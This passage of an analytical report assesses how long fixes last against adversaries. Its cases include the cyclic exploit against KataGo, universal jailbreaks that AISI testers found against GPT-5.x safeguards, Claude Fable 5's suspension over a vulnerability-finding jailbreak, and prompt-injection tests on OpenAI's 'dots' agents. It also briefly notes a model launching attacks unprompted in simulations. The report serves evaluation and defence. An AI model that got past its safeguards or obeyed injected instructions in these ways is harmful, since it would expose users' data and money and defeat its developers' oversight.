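Ju and colleagues also used the same games to train a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It played better, and the attack's estimated chance of success fell sharply, to about 24%. But they measured this on 24 recorded games from Wang and colleagues' attacker. The attacker can't adapt in a recorded game, so this result resembles KataGo's good results against old attackers before anyone retrained those attackers.

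These experiments also do not establish how vulnerable KataGo is today. In May 2024 the KataGo project began releasing stronger versions with a larger network, which Tseng and colleagues did not test because their attack software would have needed more work.

### What the attacks and repairs cost

Tseng and colleagues make their computing-based definition of robustness exact by fixing the attacker's win rate. Write $\pi$ for the program, $\pi_{\text{adv}}$ for an attacker and $C(\pi_{\text{adv}})$ for the computing used to train it. The program's robustness at level $p$ is

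$$R_p(\pi)=\min\{C(\pi_{\text{adv}}) : \pi_{\text{adv}} \text{ wins at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games}\}$$

where the attacker may use no more computing per move than the program does. Nobody can try every way of training an attacker, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on this number. A cheaper attack might exist.

The ratios in the tables are $R_p$ divided by the compute used to train the program. For a 50% win rate, the true ratio can't be above 100%, since anyone could use as much compute as KataGo's developers did, train an equally good program and win half the games against KataGo. The large-ring attack shows that the ratio was at most 9% for the May 2024 version.

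The 9% figure compares the compute used for the attack with all the compute ever used to train KataGo, most of which went into ordinary Go rather than repairs. It therefore doesn't show that attackers can undo a repair with a tenth of the compute the repair took. In the nine-round experiment, the repairs took 282 GPU-days altogether, while the nine new attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. A single repair took between 8 and 85 GPU-days, and a single attacker between 238 and 1,195.

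The same seems to be true of KataGo's own retraining. Its training between December 2023 and May 2024 took about 8,000 GPU-days. If 0.3% of that went to exploit positions, the repair took about 24 GPU-days, and the large-ring attacker that beat the retrained KataGo needed about twelve times as much additional training. This estimate is rough because the exact share isn't known and Wu added the new positions partway through.

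But Wu did not have to find the exploits. The attackers that supplied those positions had taken about 2,800 GPU-days of additional training, and the researchers gave him the results. A developer without such help has to do the search as well as the repair. In both experiments, finding a new way to beat KataGo took much more computation than teaching KataGo to resist it. The attacker's advantage was that it needed only one new version of the exploit, whereas the defender had to deal with all of them.

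### Whether more training would suffice

A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* wrote that KataGo might have "one or two bugs that some adversarial training could iron out", or it might have so many that every repair would leave another exploit to find, which would be much more worrying.

The experiments fit neither description well. Every attacker that still won often at high search used some form of the cyclic exploit. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later experiments, Wu wrote that the "atari" attack and the attack on the vision transformer were also cyclic. Only the gift attack was clearly different, and KataGo could mostly avoid it by searching further. So there is little evidence of an endless supply of unrelated weaknesses at KataGo's strongest settings, but the cyclic weakness survived repeated training aimed directly at it.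 A person who learns to deal with one kind of ring can deal with almost any other, but KataGo seems to learn particular kinds, so an attacker can look for one it hasn't learned.

In 2023 Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might make KataGo impractical to exploit. The May 2024 version had trained on 4.7 times as much adversarial data as the May 2023 version, yet an attacker still won three-quarters of its games against the newer version at 4,096 visits. This is evidence that a modest increase isn't enough, but a hundredfold increase might still work, particularly if the training included a much wider range of rings.

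The nine-round experiment gives some reason for optimism, since KataGo could still beat earlier attackers and the two outside attackers stopped improving before they could win often at 4,096 visits. But an attacker that has stopped improving may start again. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even against a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues couldn't tell whether the "atari" attacker had reached its limit or would also have improved suddenly with more training.

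"Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?" suggests finding attacks with less computation, so that KataGo can train on many more of them, and finding ways for it to learn more from each one. The second suggestion seems more important, because a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation, while KataGo trained on many examples without learning the general rule. None of these experiments trained KataGo against a population of opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar.

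### Whether Go is an easy case

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be unusually easy to defend. KataGo plays far better than any human, and an attacker can only make legal moves, which allows much less freedom than writing to a chatbot. Because Go is a contest, a program that trains by playing it should also get practice against attacks throughout training. The researchers also knew which exploit to defend against. They argue that if repairs fail under these conditions, more general systems will probably be even harder to repair.

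That argument is fairly strong, but some features of Go favour the attacker. Anyone can download KataGo and practise against it for months without its developer noticing. KataGo also can't refuse to move or ask a person for help, and one bad mistake can lose the game. A company that hosts its own chatbot can change its defences during an attack, an option that Tseng and colleagues mention but didn't test. KataGo is probably a better guide to models that people can download than to those that stay on a company's servers.

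Wu also had good reasons not to do everything possible to repair KataGo. Most people use it to practise or to study games, and they lose nothing if a stranger can trick it with a ring, but they would notice if it got worse at ordinary Go. Board size matters too, because none of Tseng and colleagues' attackers won with their exploits on boards smaller than 11 by 11, although they had trained much less on small boards. A club that used KataGo only on 9-by-9 boards would have had no known exploit to worry about, even before the repairs.

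## What followed fixes in deployed language models

Less is publicly known about repairs to chatbots than about repairs to KataGo. Outsiders can't download ChatGPT or Claude and practise against it for a year, so most of what they know about a repair comes from the company that made the chatbot. The closest equivalent to the Go experiments is a series of tests in which a government institute attacks a company's safeguards, waits for the repair and attacks again. The testers record hours of expert work instead of GPU-days, and the company usually publishes only a paragraph or two about each series.

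### OpenAI's rounds with the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI and UK AISI worked this way in the tests of biological safeguards described earlier, which ran from May to August 2025 with meetings about once a week. OpenAI's published results from 2026 mostly concern hacking.

In the spring of 2026, AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which drew forbidden answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked when the model was carrying out a task over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the new version it gave AISI to check had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked.

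The Decoder treats the six-hour jailbreak as further proof that even the most capable models have this weakness, but the failed check matters more for judging the repair. OpenAI doesn't describe the configuration problem, but such a problem could easily invalidate a test. Suppose the furniture shop's engineer rewrites the refund filter and sends the tester a copy of the chatbot with the filter switched off by mistake. The tester gets a refund at once without ever testing the new filter. If the copy instead has no connection to the payment system, every attack fails whether or not the filter works.

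OpenAI did have other evidence for GPT-5.5. Outside red teams had run their own campaigns, and the final safeguards blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that those teams found and OpenAI verified. This was a replay test, so it covers only what those teams found. OpenAI does not say that the final safeguards blocked AISI's jailbreak.

In the rounds on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI described in July 2026, AISI's testers had grey-box access. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and the exact wording of the policies it enforces, and they could see how the classifiers labelled each message as they sent it. They found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some of these let GPT-5.6 work through long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and did not seem to weaken its performance on public hacking tests.

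By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. If AISI is right, OpenAI can claim at most that the reported exploits no longer work, because other exploits in the same families probably still do. OpenAI also gives no figures from a retest of AISI's jailbreaks on the launch version.

Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked GPT-5.6, starting on June 3, about five weeks before OpenAI published the results. They too could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts. OpenAI first ran a quick check of whether each jailbreak worked on several different requests, then tried the promising ones on longer hacking tasks. OpenAI says it had dealt with all of these teams' findings before launch, which is a firmer claim than it makes about AISI's findings.

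### The automated attack that fell to zero

OpenAI's own search for universal jailbreaks seems much more reassuring. It used over 700,000 hours of computing time on A100-class processors. The best attack it found, mentioned earlier, fell from a 10% success rate to 0% on a set of hacking tasks after further repairs.

Meanwhile, AISI's testers, working on the same family of models, kept finding other universal jailbreaks in hours. The two results aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI doesn't report how many of those tasks AISI's jailbreaks solved with the safeguards on. Still, a search that misses jailbreaks experts can find in hours is a poor guide to what they will find next. AISI's access to the safeguards probably helped. Its testers may also have had better tools. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks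 against the best-defended systems.

The 0% result also covers only that one jailbreak. A more useful test would spend another 700,000 hours searching for jailbreaks of the repaired system and report how well the best new one works. If it worked on 8% of the tasks, the repair would have achieved little, whereas a rate of 0.1% would give OpenAI good evidence that this kind of search had become much less productive.

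### How much a jailbreak has to do

OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks and less about those that work for only one particular task. This is because serious hacking with a language model takes dozens or hundreds of turns. If the attacker needs a fresh jailbreak for each turn, OpenAI argues, the model does the task less well and the attacker's effort grows exponentially.

Suppose a narrow jailbreak gets through on 90% of turns and the task takes 50 turns. If the turns are independent and a single block ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is

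$$0.9^{50}\approx 0.5\%$$

That looks like strong protection. But an attacker who may try each turn up to three times fails on a given turn only once in a thousand, and the chance of finishing becomes

$$(1-0.1^3)^{50}\approx 95\%$$

So the argument holds only if something stops people from retrying. OpenAI reviews accounts that set off its monitors too often and can restrict or ban them. The first calculation is closer to the truth if OpenAI bans the attacker after a handful of blocked turns, while the second is closer if the attacker has many spare accounts.

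In any case, the argument doesn't cover the jailbreaks AISI found. They were universal, and some worked through long tasks, which is the kind OpenAI says it most wants to block. OpenAI also argues that ordinary attackers would set off alarms before they succeeded. That may well be true of most of them, but OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of how long it would take to develop one of AISI's jailbreaks from an ordinary account.

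### Later models

A repair has to keep working when the model it protects changes. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put updated versions of two GPT-5.6 models into ChatGPT, while people using its coding tool, Codex, kept the July versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which describes the update, says that the new versions use the safeguards developed for the old ones.

OpenAI tested how well the updated models refuse harmful requests by themselves, and the results were mixed but close to July's. The larger model's score rose from 98.1% to 99.9% on hacking prompts drawn from real use and fell from 99.8% to 98.2% on artificial ones. These tests don't show whether AISI's jailbreaks, or OpenAI's fixes for them, work the same way on the updated model. A business that uses ChatGPT and relies on the July results is relying on tests of a slightly different system.

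GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, seems to be a bigger step. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own tests with hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI credits new training techniques, so the improvement is in the model itself and should help even when a classifier misses something.

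OpenAI chose the jailbreaks, though, and a developer can prepare a model for attacks it already has. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes two further checks. OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure Astra resisted them, and it tested Astra against its latest automated attackers. The second check is more informative, but the overview gives no success rates for it.

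The overview also gives no AISI result to add to the series that began with six hours for GPT-5.5. None of the titles of AISI's posts from September and October 2026 mentions a jailbreak test of Astra. One September post is about Astra, but it covers attacks that the model launched in simulations without being asked to. Retraining a model to refuse jailbreaks wouldn't necessarily prevent such attacks.

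Progress from one model to the next hasn't been steady either. On difficult prompts about severe biological misuse, the share of safe answers fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of harmless biology questions answered rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. Astra then gave safe answers 99.8% of the time and answered 97.8% of the harmless questions, according to OpenAI. Anyone who had approved GPT-5.5 for work near the boundary between harmless and dangerous biology would have had to check again after each release.

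OpenAI has since released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the same safeguards it describes for GPT-5.6. It must at least have retrained the activation classifiers for GPT-6 Sol, but AISI got past this overall design in every round. The newer models' better refusals may make up for that, but only another round of attacks would show whether they do.

### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

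Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The same day, it gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The US government then learned of the report by Amazon researchers on getting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12 the government put export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1, 19 days after its suspension. Mythos 5 returned first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it.

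According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That supports the first of the three claims a developer might make, that the reported exploit no longer works, but the support is incomplete because Anthropic doesn't state how many cases it tried or who wrote them. If it tried 300 and two got through, the measured block rate would be 99.3%, but the true rate could be as low as about 98%. Anthropic also says that the few answers that get through may contain information too vague to help an attacker, in which case even someone who keeps trying would gain little.

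The second claim is that variants no longer work. Anthropic describes the classifier as targeting the behaviour in the report, which suggests that it should catch other prompts that lead to the same behaviour. The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, so it reacts to more than one particular prompt. But a filter can block harmless requests and still miss attacks. The shop's filter might block every customer who mentions a member of staff and still let through one who claims to be the courier. Anthropic has not published a block rate for variants held back from the classifier's training, which would help test this claim.

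For the third claim, that finding any new exploit takes too much effort, the main evidence is the opinion of CAISI, the US government centre that also tested ChatGPT Agent. Its researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they are, in Anthropic's words, "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't report how long CAISI spent, what access it had or how many attacks it tried. CAISI's praise covers both the new safeguards and the old ones that Amazon's researchers got past, so it can't show that the repair made a difference. It may still be good evidence that the system as a whole is hard to attack, and that Amazon's technique was an exception.

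### Whether the finding was minor

Anthropic considers Amazon's finding a minor jailbreak, which reached only into the safety margin and unlocked routine defensive work that weaker models could also do.

The way the repair handles blocked requests fits this view. Fable 5 passes requests that the new classifier blocks to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus refuses, a person who uses Amazon's technique today might get much the same answer from the weaker model. If Anthropic is right about the finding, this does no harm, but the repair also did little for security while blocking more of programmers' requests by mistake. Anthropic does not say how many more, but says it will keep refining the classifier to reduce these mistakes.

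Not all of the critics disagree with Anthropic about the vulnerabilities in the report. Tom's Hardware objected that the classifier leaves the model's underlying ability in place, so there may be another way to reach it. Mythos 5 shows how great that ability is, since Anthropic describes it as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's concern about developers grading jailbreaks of their own models also applies, because Anthropic itself ran the comparison with weaker models and published the result. The standing process CNAS proposed for reproducing such reports would have given the government an independent answer, perhaps in less than two weeks.

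The comparison also doesn't show what the technique could do on harder targets. Neither does the government's decision to lift the controls, because the government might have been persuaded either by Anthropic's evidence that the finding was minor or by the new classifier that blocked the technique.

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of the model, though it expected people to find minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. It set up a programme to collect jailbreaks for hacking on HackerOne, where security researchers report flaws to companies. FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak either. The most serious contrary result is a jailbreak that AISI developed in hours, according to CNAS. That result would show how long the July repair lasted only if AISI had attacked the repaired version.

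People also post claims to have bypassed a model's safeguards, as a hacker did soon after Fable 5's launch. Such a claim shouldn't count as a bypass of the July repair until someone else has reproduced it on the July version and checked how useful the answers were.

### Prompt injection in agents

Language models that read email and browse the web need repairs against prompt injection, and OpenAI has run the same tests on several models in a row. In one test, the hidden instructions arrive through connected apps. In the other, which covers search and calls to other programs, the attacks have largely the same format but are stronger. OpenAI gives these scores, where 100% means that the model resisted every attack:

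| Model | Known attacks through connected apps | Stronger attacks through search and other programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

The stronger attacks still worked on GPT-5.4 about 30% of the time, even though the first column alone makes the problem look nearly solved by GPT-5.2 and fully solved by GPT-5.4. The columns differ in tools as well as attack strength, so the gap between them isn't purely a measure of how well a repair carries over to variants. Results in the second column have also improved a great deal, with GPT-5.6 Sol letting through fewer than a third as many of the stronger attacks as GPT-5.4, but both columns still cover only fixed collections of known attacks.

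In August 2026 OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it trains by self-play to find new attacks, especially ones like those a person would write. OpenAI scores GPT-Red by the share of its attempts that succeed, which can understate how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. If GPT-Red needed 50 attempts to hijack each of 100 agents, it would score 2% even though it hijacked every agent.

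OpenAI used a version of GPT-Red again before it launched *dots*, agents powered by GPT-6 Astra that run all the time and have their own computer and browser. A dot can read its owner's messages, handle recurring jobs and follow up by email or text. A stranger can send it a hidden instruction just by writing to its owner, which makes it an attractive target.

In the first test, OpenAI gave a dot 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red, and repeated this 100 times. The attacks tried to make the dot reveal private information, forward mail or redirect payments. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In the second test, which was adaptive, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email using the dot's responses to earlier versions. OpenAI counted 2,638 valid attempts across 100 such chains, and none succeeded. GPT-Red knew the rules for when a dot should ask its owner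 for confirmation.

These results are good, but weaker than the large numbers make them look. Dividing 3 by 2,638 gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the success rate per attempt. But the attempts within a chain are revisions of the same email, and there were only 100 chains. If each chain counts as one attack, up to 3% of such attacks might succeed. Both bounds apply only to attackers that work like GPT-Red.

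The human testers did better. They posed as colleagues, online shops and other automated agents, and found cases in which dots disclosed sensitive information too readily or failed to ask the owner first. OpenAI rewrote the confirmation rules and retested selected scenarios, including some in which the owner had told the dot never to ask permission. The new rules fixed the problem in the retested scenarios. OpenAI doesn't state whether GPT-Red's attacks came before or after this repair, so an evaluator can't tell which version resisted them.

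OpenAI launched dots while it was still working on known vulnerabilities. It argues that the remaining attacks need a lot of preparation and either a very permissive owner or advanced techniques that combine several channels. It adds that testers often had trouble reproducing them. The requirements would put off many attackers, but the difficulty of reproducing an attack is less reassuring, because an attacker can send the same email to many people. If an attack works once in 500 tries and the attacker sends it to 10,000 owners of dots, about 20 of them will lose something. The retests covered selected scenarios, so they support the claim that particular exploits no longer work but don't show how soon someone will find a variant.

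### How long the repairs lasted

| System | Repair | Time to the next exploit | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Several updates after a universal jailbreak that took six hours to develop | Unknown, because AISI couldn't check the final version | UK AISI |
| GPT-5.6, between rounds | Blocks for each jailbreak that AISI reported | Often hours of expert work | UK AISI, with grey-box access |
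| GPT-5.6, automated attack | Further safeguards, which cut one attack from 10% to 0% | Unknown, because both figures describe the same attack | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | A new classifier that blocks one technique in over 99% of cases | Unknown, because Anthropic reported a block rate only | Anthropic, with tests by CAISI |
| Dots | New rules on when to ask the owner | Unknown, because OpenAI reported only retests of selected scenarios | OpenAI and outside testers |

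Only the second row contains a time, and it comes from testers who are very different from typical attackers. AISI's experts had grey-box access and experience with OpenAI's safeguards from earlier rounds. OpenAI points out that its private testers also build up knowledge and techniques over many launches. "Six hours" and "within hours" don't include that earlier work. A newcomer with an ordinary account would need much longer. Criminals have no reason to report how long a repair delayed them, so the companies will know only about the ones they catch.

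## How soon fixes failed in other games, software and cars

Repairs to some other systems are better documented in public than repairs to chatbots. OpenAI and DeepMind published the results of games against people who were trying to win, software makers record the flaws they catch attackers using, and road-safety regulators collect reports of crashes. Some of these records show how soon a repaired system failed again, and why.

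### A week of repairs to a Dota 2 bot

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players attack each other's base. OpenAI built a bot for a one-against-one version and took it to The International, the game's yearly championship, in August 2017. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot won eight of its nine games against three strong players on August 7.

The bot lost to a professional called Pajkatt, who bought a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early. He baited the bot into a fight, then healed himself. The bot had practised with only a few dozen approved combinations of items and had never met an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI added Pajkatt's combination to the list and gave the bot more practice against itself. On Wednesday it beat Arteezy, one of the world's top players, 10–0. On Thursday it beat Sumail, the top one-on-one player, 6–0, and Sumail called it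 unbeatable.

OpenAI also let people at the championship try to beat the bot however they liked. The players found three kinds of exploit in over 1,000 games. One was to get dozens of creeps, the game's computer-controlled soldiers, to chase the player around the map until the bot's tower fell. Another was to buy two items that made the player much faster than the bot at the start, which allowed an early kill. The third was to land several attacks in quick succession at the very beginning, which took a lot of skill.

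The speed exploit resembles Pajkatt's, since both begin with an unexpected purchase. OpenAI's repair taught the bot about one such purchase, but by August 16, nine days after Pajkatt's win, players had won with another. OpenAI thought it could fix all three exploits the way it had fixed the bot's weakness to the wand, but it reported no such repairs because it had moved on to the five-player game. Nobody knows how many more rounds of repair the bot would have needed.

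OpenAI also made a temporary patch that week. On Wednesday afternoon it noticed that its newest version lost a lot of health at the start of each game. The bot had learned to do this while practising against copies of itself, to bait them into attacking. More practice eventually taught it to counter the trick, but Arteezy was due at four o'clock, so OpenAI used Monday's version for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game. It finished joining the two with twenty minutes to spare.

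### OpenAI Five against the public

The five-player program, OpenAI Five, lost its matches at the 2018 championship. After eight times as much training, it beat the reigning world champions 2–0 on April 13, 2019. Clever strategies could beat OpenAI's one-against-one bot, so OpenAI (2019) invited the public to play OpenAI Five from April 18 to 21 to find out whether such strategies could beat it too.

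According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the program played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Its win rate was 99.4%, or 99.0% if the 3,140 games that the humans abandoned are left out.

Nobody beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot in public matches until the 459th game, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The winners were mostly experts, and 63% of them held the game's highest rank. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. The results support him, but they cover only three days of play.

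The system won 99% of its games against everybody else, but one team beat it ten times in a row, which was nearly a quarter of all the human wins. ONE Esports reports that the team kept using the same strategy, called split-pushing, attacking in several places so that the opponents can't defend them all.

OpenAI Five couldn't adapt to the team's split-pushing because OpenAI had switched off its learning for the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains. OpenAI then retired it from competition. A retrained version might have learned to counter split-pushing in general, or only that team's way of doing it. Nobody trained a program to attack OpenAI Five, though it took such a program to find KataGo's worst weakness.

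### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind tried to find exploits in AlphaStar before human opponents did. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a game in which players build bases and armies and fight in real time. Korzekwa (2019) describes its early matches in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. In December 2018 AlphaStar won all ten games against two professionals, five of them against a player called MaNa. In January 2019 MaNa beat a new version in a live match by exploiting the program's obvious failure to manage its units.

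DeepMind had changed the program before this loss, so the result isn't clear evidence that a program can lose its reliability in a month. The new version could see only about one screen of the map at a time, as a human does, and had trained for half as long. Korzekwa suspects that these handicaps explain the loss better than a flaw that earlier versions shared and MaNa needed a few games to find.

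The later version of AlphaStar trained in a league, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe in detail. The league had three kinds of player:

- Three *main agents*, one for each of the game's three races, trained to beat everyone, including past versions of all the players.
- Three *main exploiters* played only against the current main agents and looked for weaknesses in them.
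- Six *league exploiters* looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

A main agent played most often against the opponents that beat it most often. If three past opponents beat it 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, it would meet them in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. This is a practical version of training against whichever attack does the most damage. DeepMind also reset the exploiters periodically so they would look for new strategies instead of refining old ones.

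Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 specialised processors. Nine of the twelve agents were exploiters, so DeepMind used three-quarters of the league's computing to search for weaknesses. KataGo's developer gave the cyclic exploit less than 1% of the program's training games. In a smaller DeepMind experiment, main agents reached a rating of 1,540 when they trained without exploiters and 1,824 when they trained with both kinds of exploiter. On the usual Elo scale, a player with that lead should win about 84% of games.

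The finished version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official server. That is good evidence of its strength, but each of the three final agents played only 30 games there, anonymously, against whomever the server chose. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if people could play it repeatedly. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher quoted by Garisto (2019), thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen. Letting strong players, or a newly trained attacker, practise against a fixed copy for several months would have settled this, but nobody ran that test.

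### Libratus and the bets it had not prepared for

Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, repaired itself more systematically. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four top professionals over 20 days. It beat each of them individually and won overall by about 15 big blinds per hundred hands, which is a large margin. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

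In no-limit poker a player can bet almost any amount, so no program can prepare a response to every sequence of bets. Brown and Sandholm (2017) had their program Libratus prepare responses to a selection of bet sizes and, in the early rounds, treat any other bet as the nearest size on its list. If the list contains $100 and $200, Libratus treats a $150 bet as one of those, although the best response to $150 is probably quite different. An opponent who noticed this could exploit it by repeatedly betting $150.

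The professionals' play guided Libratus's nightly repairs. Each night, the program selected the opening-round bets that they had used most and that were furthest from any size on its list. It calculated responses to some of them and added those it had finished by morning. If the list already contained $100 and $200, for example, adding $150 would reduce the greatest possible distance between a bet in that range and a prepared size from $50 to $25.

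Libratus calculated how to play soundly after a $150 bet, whoever made it, and mostly didn't try to exploit the professionals' own habits. Brown and Sandholm therefore call these repairs "universal". A chatbot filter fitted to one attacker's wording, by contrast, may do nothing against the next attacker.

In later rounds Libratus worked out its responses during the hand, and for this Brown and Sandholm could prove a limit on the damage. They define a strategy's *exploitability*, $E$, as how much more it would lose to the worst possible opponent than perfect play would. Suppose Libratus recalculates part of its strategy $\sigma$. Write $\sigma'$ for the result and $\sigma^*$ for the best strategy that it could have reached by changing only that part. Then

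$$E(\sigma') \le E(\sigma^*) + 2\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest error in Libratus's estimates of what the opponent can win from each situation. If no estimate is off by more than $5 a hand, even the worst possible opponent can gain at most $10 a hand from Libratus's failure to find the best version. Brown and Sandholm can't measure $\Delta$ exactly in the full game, so the formula gives no dollar figure for the match, but it does cover opponents that nobody has met.

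Their experiments on smaller poker games, in which a computer can calculate exploitability exactly, showed that a repair can be worse than no repair if it relies on attackers not changing their behaviour. A simpler method of recalculating part of a strategy assumes that the opponent will keep playing as expected. It gave excellent results in one game, but in another it made the program almost ten times more exploitable than if it had recalculated nothing. The method with the guarantee cut exploitability by more than three quarters in every game.

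The match can't show how much the overnight repairs contributed, because Libratus was using all its methods at once. It does show that a program can repair itself daily while experts probe it for weaknesses, and still beat them heavily at the end.

### Software fixes that attackers got around

Software companies have far more experience of repairing systems under attack. Google researchers track *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. Stone (2022) reports that at least nine of the 18 zero-days detected in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that had already been patched. Four were variants of zero-days from 2021, so attackers had exploited a new version within about a year. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports that 17 of the 41 zero-days in all of 2022 were variants, or 41%, up from 25% in 2020.

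Google calls a patch *correct* if it stops all exploitation of the flaw it addresses, and *comprehensive* if it also applies the fix everywhere the flaw occurs. Stone describes how several patches fell short:

| Software | What the earlier fix did | How attackers got back in |
|---|---|---|
| Windows (win32k) | Blocked the route that the known exploit took | By another route to the same flaw |
| Chromium (property access) | Blocked the route that the known exploit took | By another route, and the next fix was incomplete too |
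| iOS (IOMobileFrameBuffer) | Checked that a size was not too large | The fix didn't check whether it was too small |
| Windows (PetitPotam) | Closed the flaw | A later change reopened it |

A similar problem occurred in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser. Stone (2022), in a separate post, explains that WebKit's developers completely fixed a flaw in 2013, but a change in 2016 undid the fix, and attackers were using the flaw in 2022. A tester who approved the fix in 2013 would have been right at the time, but the approval no longer held after the 2016 change, even though no attacker had found a way around the fix.

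The 41% is a share of the attacks, not of the repairs, so it doesn't show how often patches fail. If software makers had fixed 1,000 flaws in the preceding years and attackers had found ways around 17 of the fixes, only 1.7% of the fixes would have failed. Google doesn't report how many flaws were fixed, so readers can't calculate the true rate. It also says that the increase since 2020 may partly reflect better detection of variants. The figures are still useful to developers trying to anticipate the next attack, since flaws similar to the last one exploited are an obvious place to look.

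A good patch also has to reach the people who need it. Beer (2022) warned in November 2022 that phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and others were still vulnerable to flaws in graphics chip software that ARM, the chip's designer, had already fixed. Google's review describes another flaw in the same software, which a researcher reported in July 2022. ARM released a fix in October, and Google caught attackers exploiting the flaw in November. Android's security update didn't include the fix until April 2023, six months after ARM released it.

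A delay like that is more dangerous now that AI can use a fix to work out an attack. In the Windows tests described earlier, Mythos Preview located most of the flaws from their fixes within hours. Attackers who had to wait for a human expert might have lost weeks of those six months, but with a model like that they could exploit the flaw for nearly the whole period. A company that releases a model's weights is in ARM's position or a worse one, because the people who build products on the model may never install the repaired version.

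### Whether old software runs out of flaws

If every repair removes a flaw and nobody adds new ones, flaws should become harder to find. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, tested this on fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security, released over seven and a half years. About 61% of the code in the latest version was older than the first version studied and had not changed since, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities were also that old. They found strong statistical evidence that the rate of reports of these older vulnerabilities fell over time. New and altered code had at most 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines, or about one per 30,000 lines, although that number will grow as people find more.

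Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had been more pessimistic. His data didn't rule out that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for many years, in which case finding and fixing them achieves very little. But in a longer study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and Firefox from 2011 to 2020, and concluded that both became less vulnerable. They add that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones, so the improvement may come mainly from leaving old code alone after fixing it.

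All these studies count only the flaws that people found, and a better search method can find ones that everybody missed. ai × security's *OpenBSD ftpd* (2026), a personal blog post, mentions a 27-year-old OpenBSD vulnerability found with Mythos and describes using another AI model, Codex 5.2, to find a 29-year-old bug in the system's file-transfer program. A personal blog is weak evidence, and attackers may not be able to use the bug. But if the ages are right, both flaws were in the code for most or all of the years that Ozment and Schechter studied, while the number of new discoveries was falling. A falling discovery rate can mean that few flaws are left, or that searchers have found nearly everything their methods can find.

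The encouraging half of this result probably doesn't apply to language models. OpenBSD improved while most of its code stayed the same. When a company retrains a chatbot, it changes many of the weights at once, and when it releases a new model, it may change all of them, so nobody can be sure that any well-tested part is unchanged. The code around a model, such as the program that pays the furniture shop's refunds, can still improve with age as OpenBSD did if the developer leaves it alone.

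### Recalled cars

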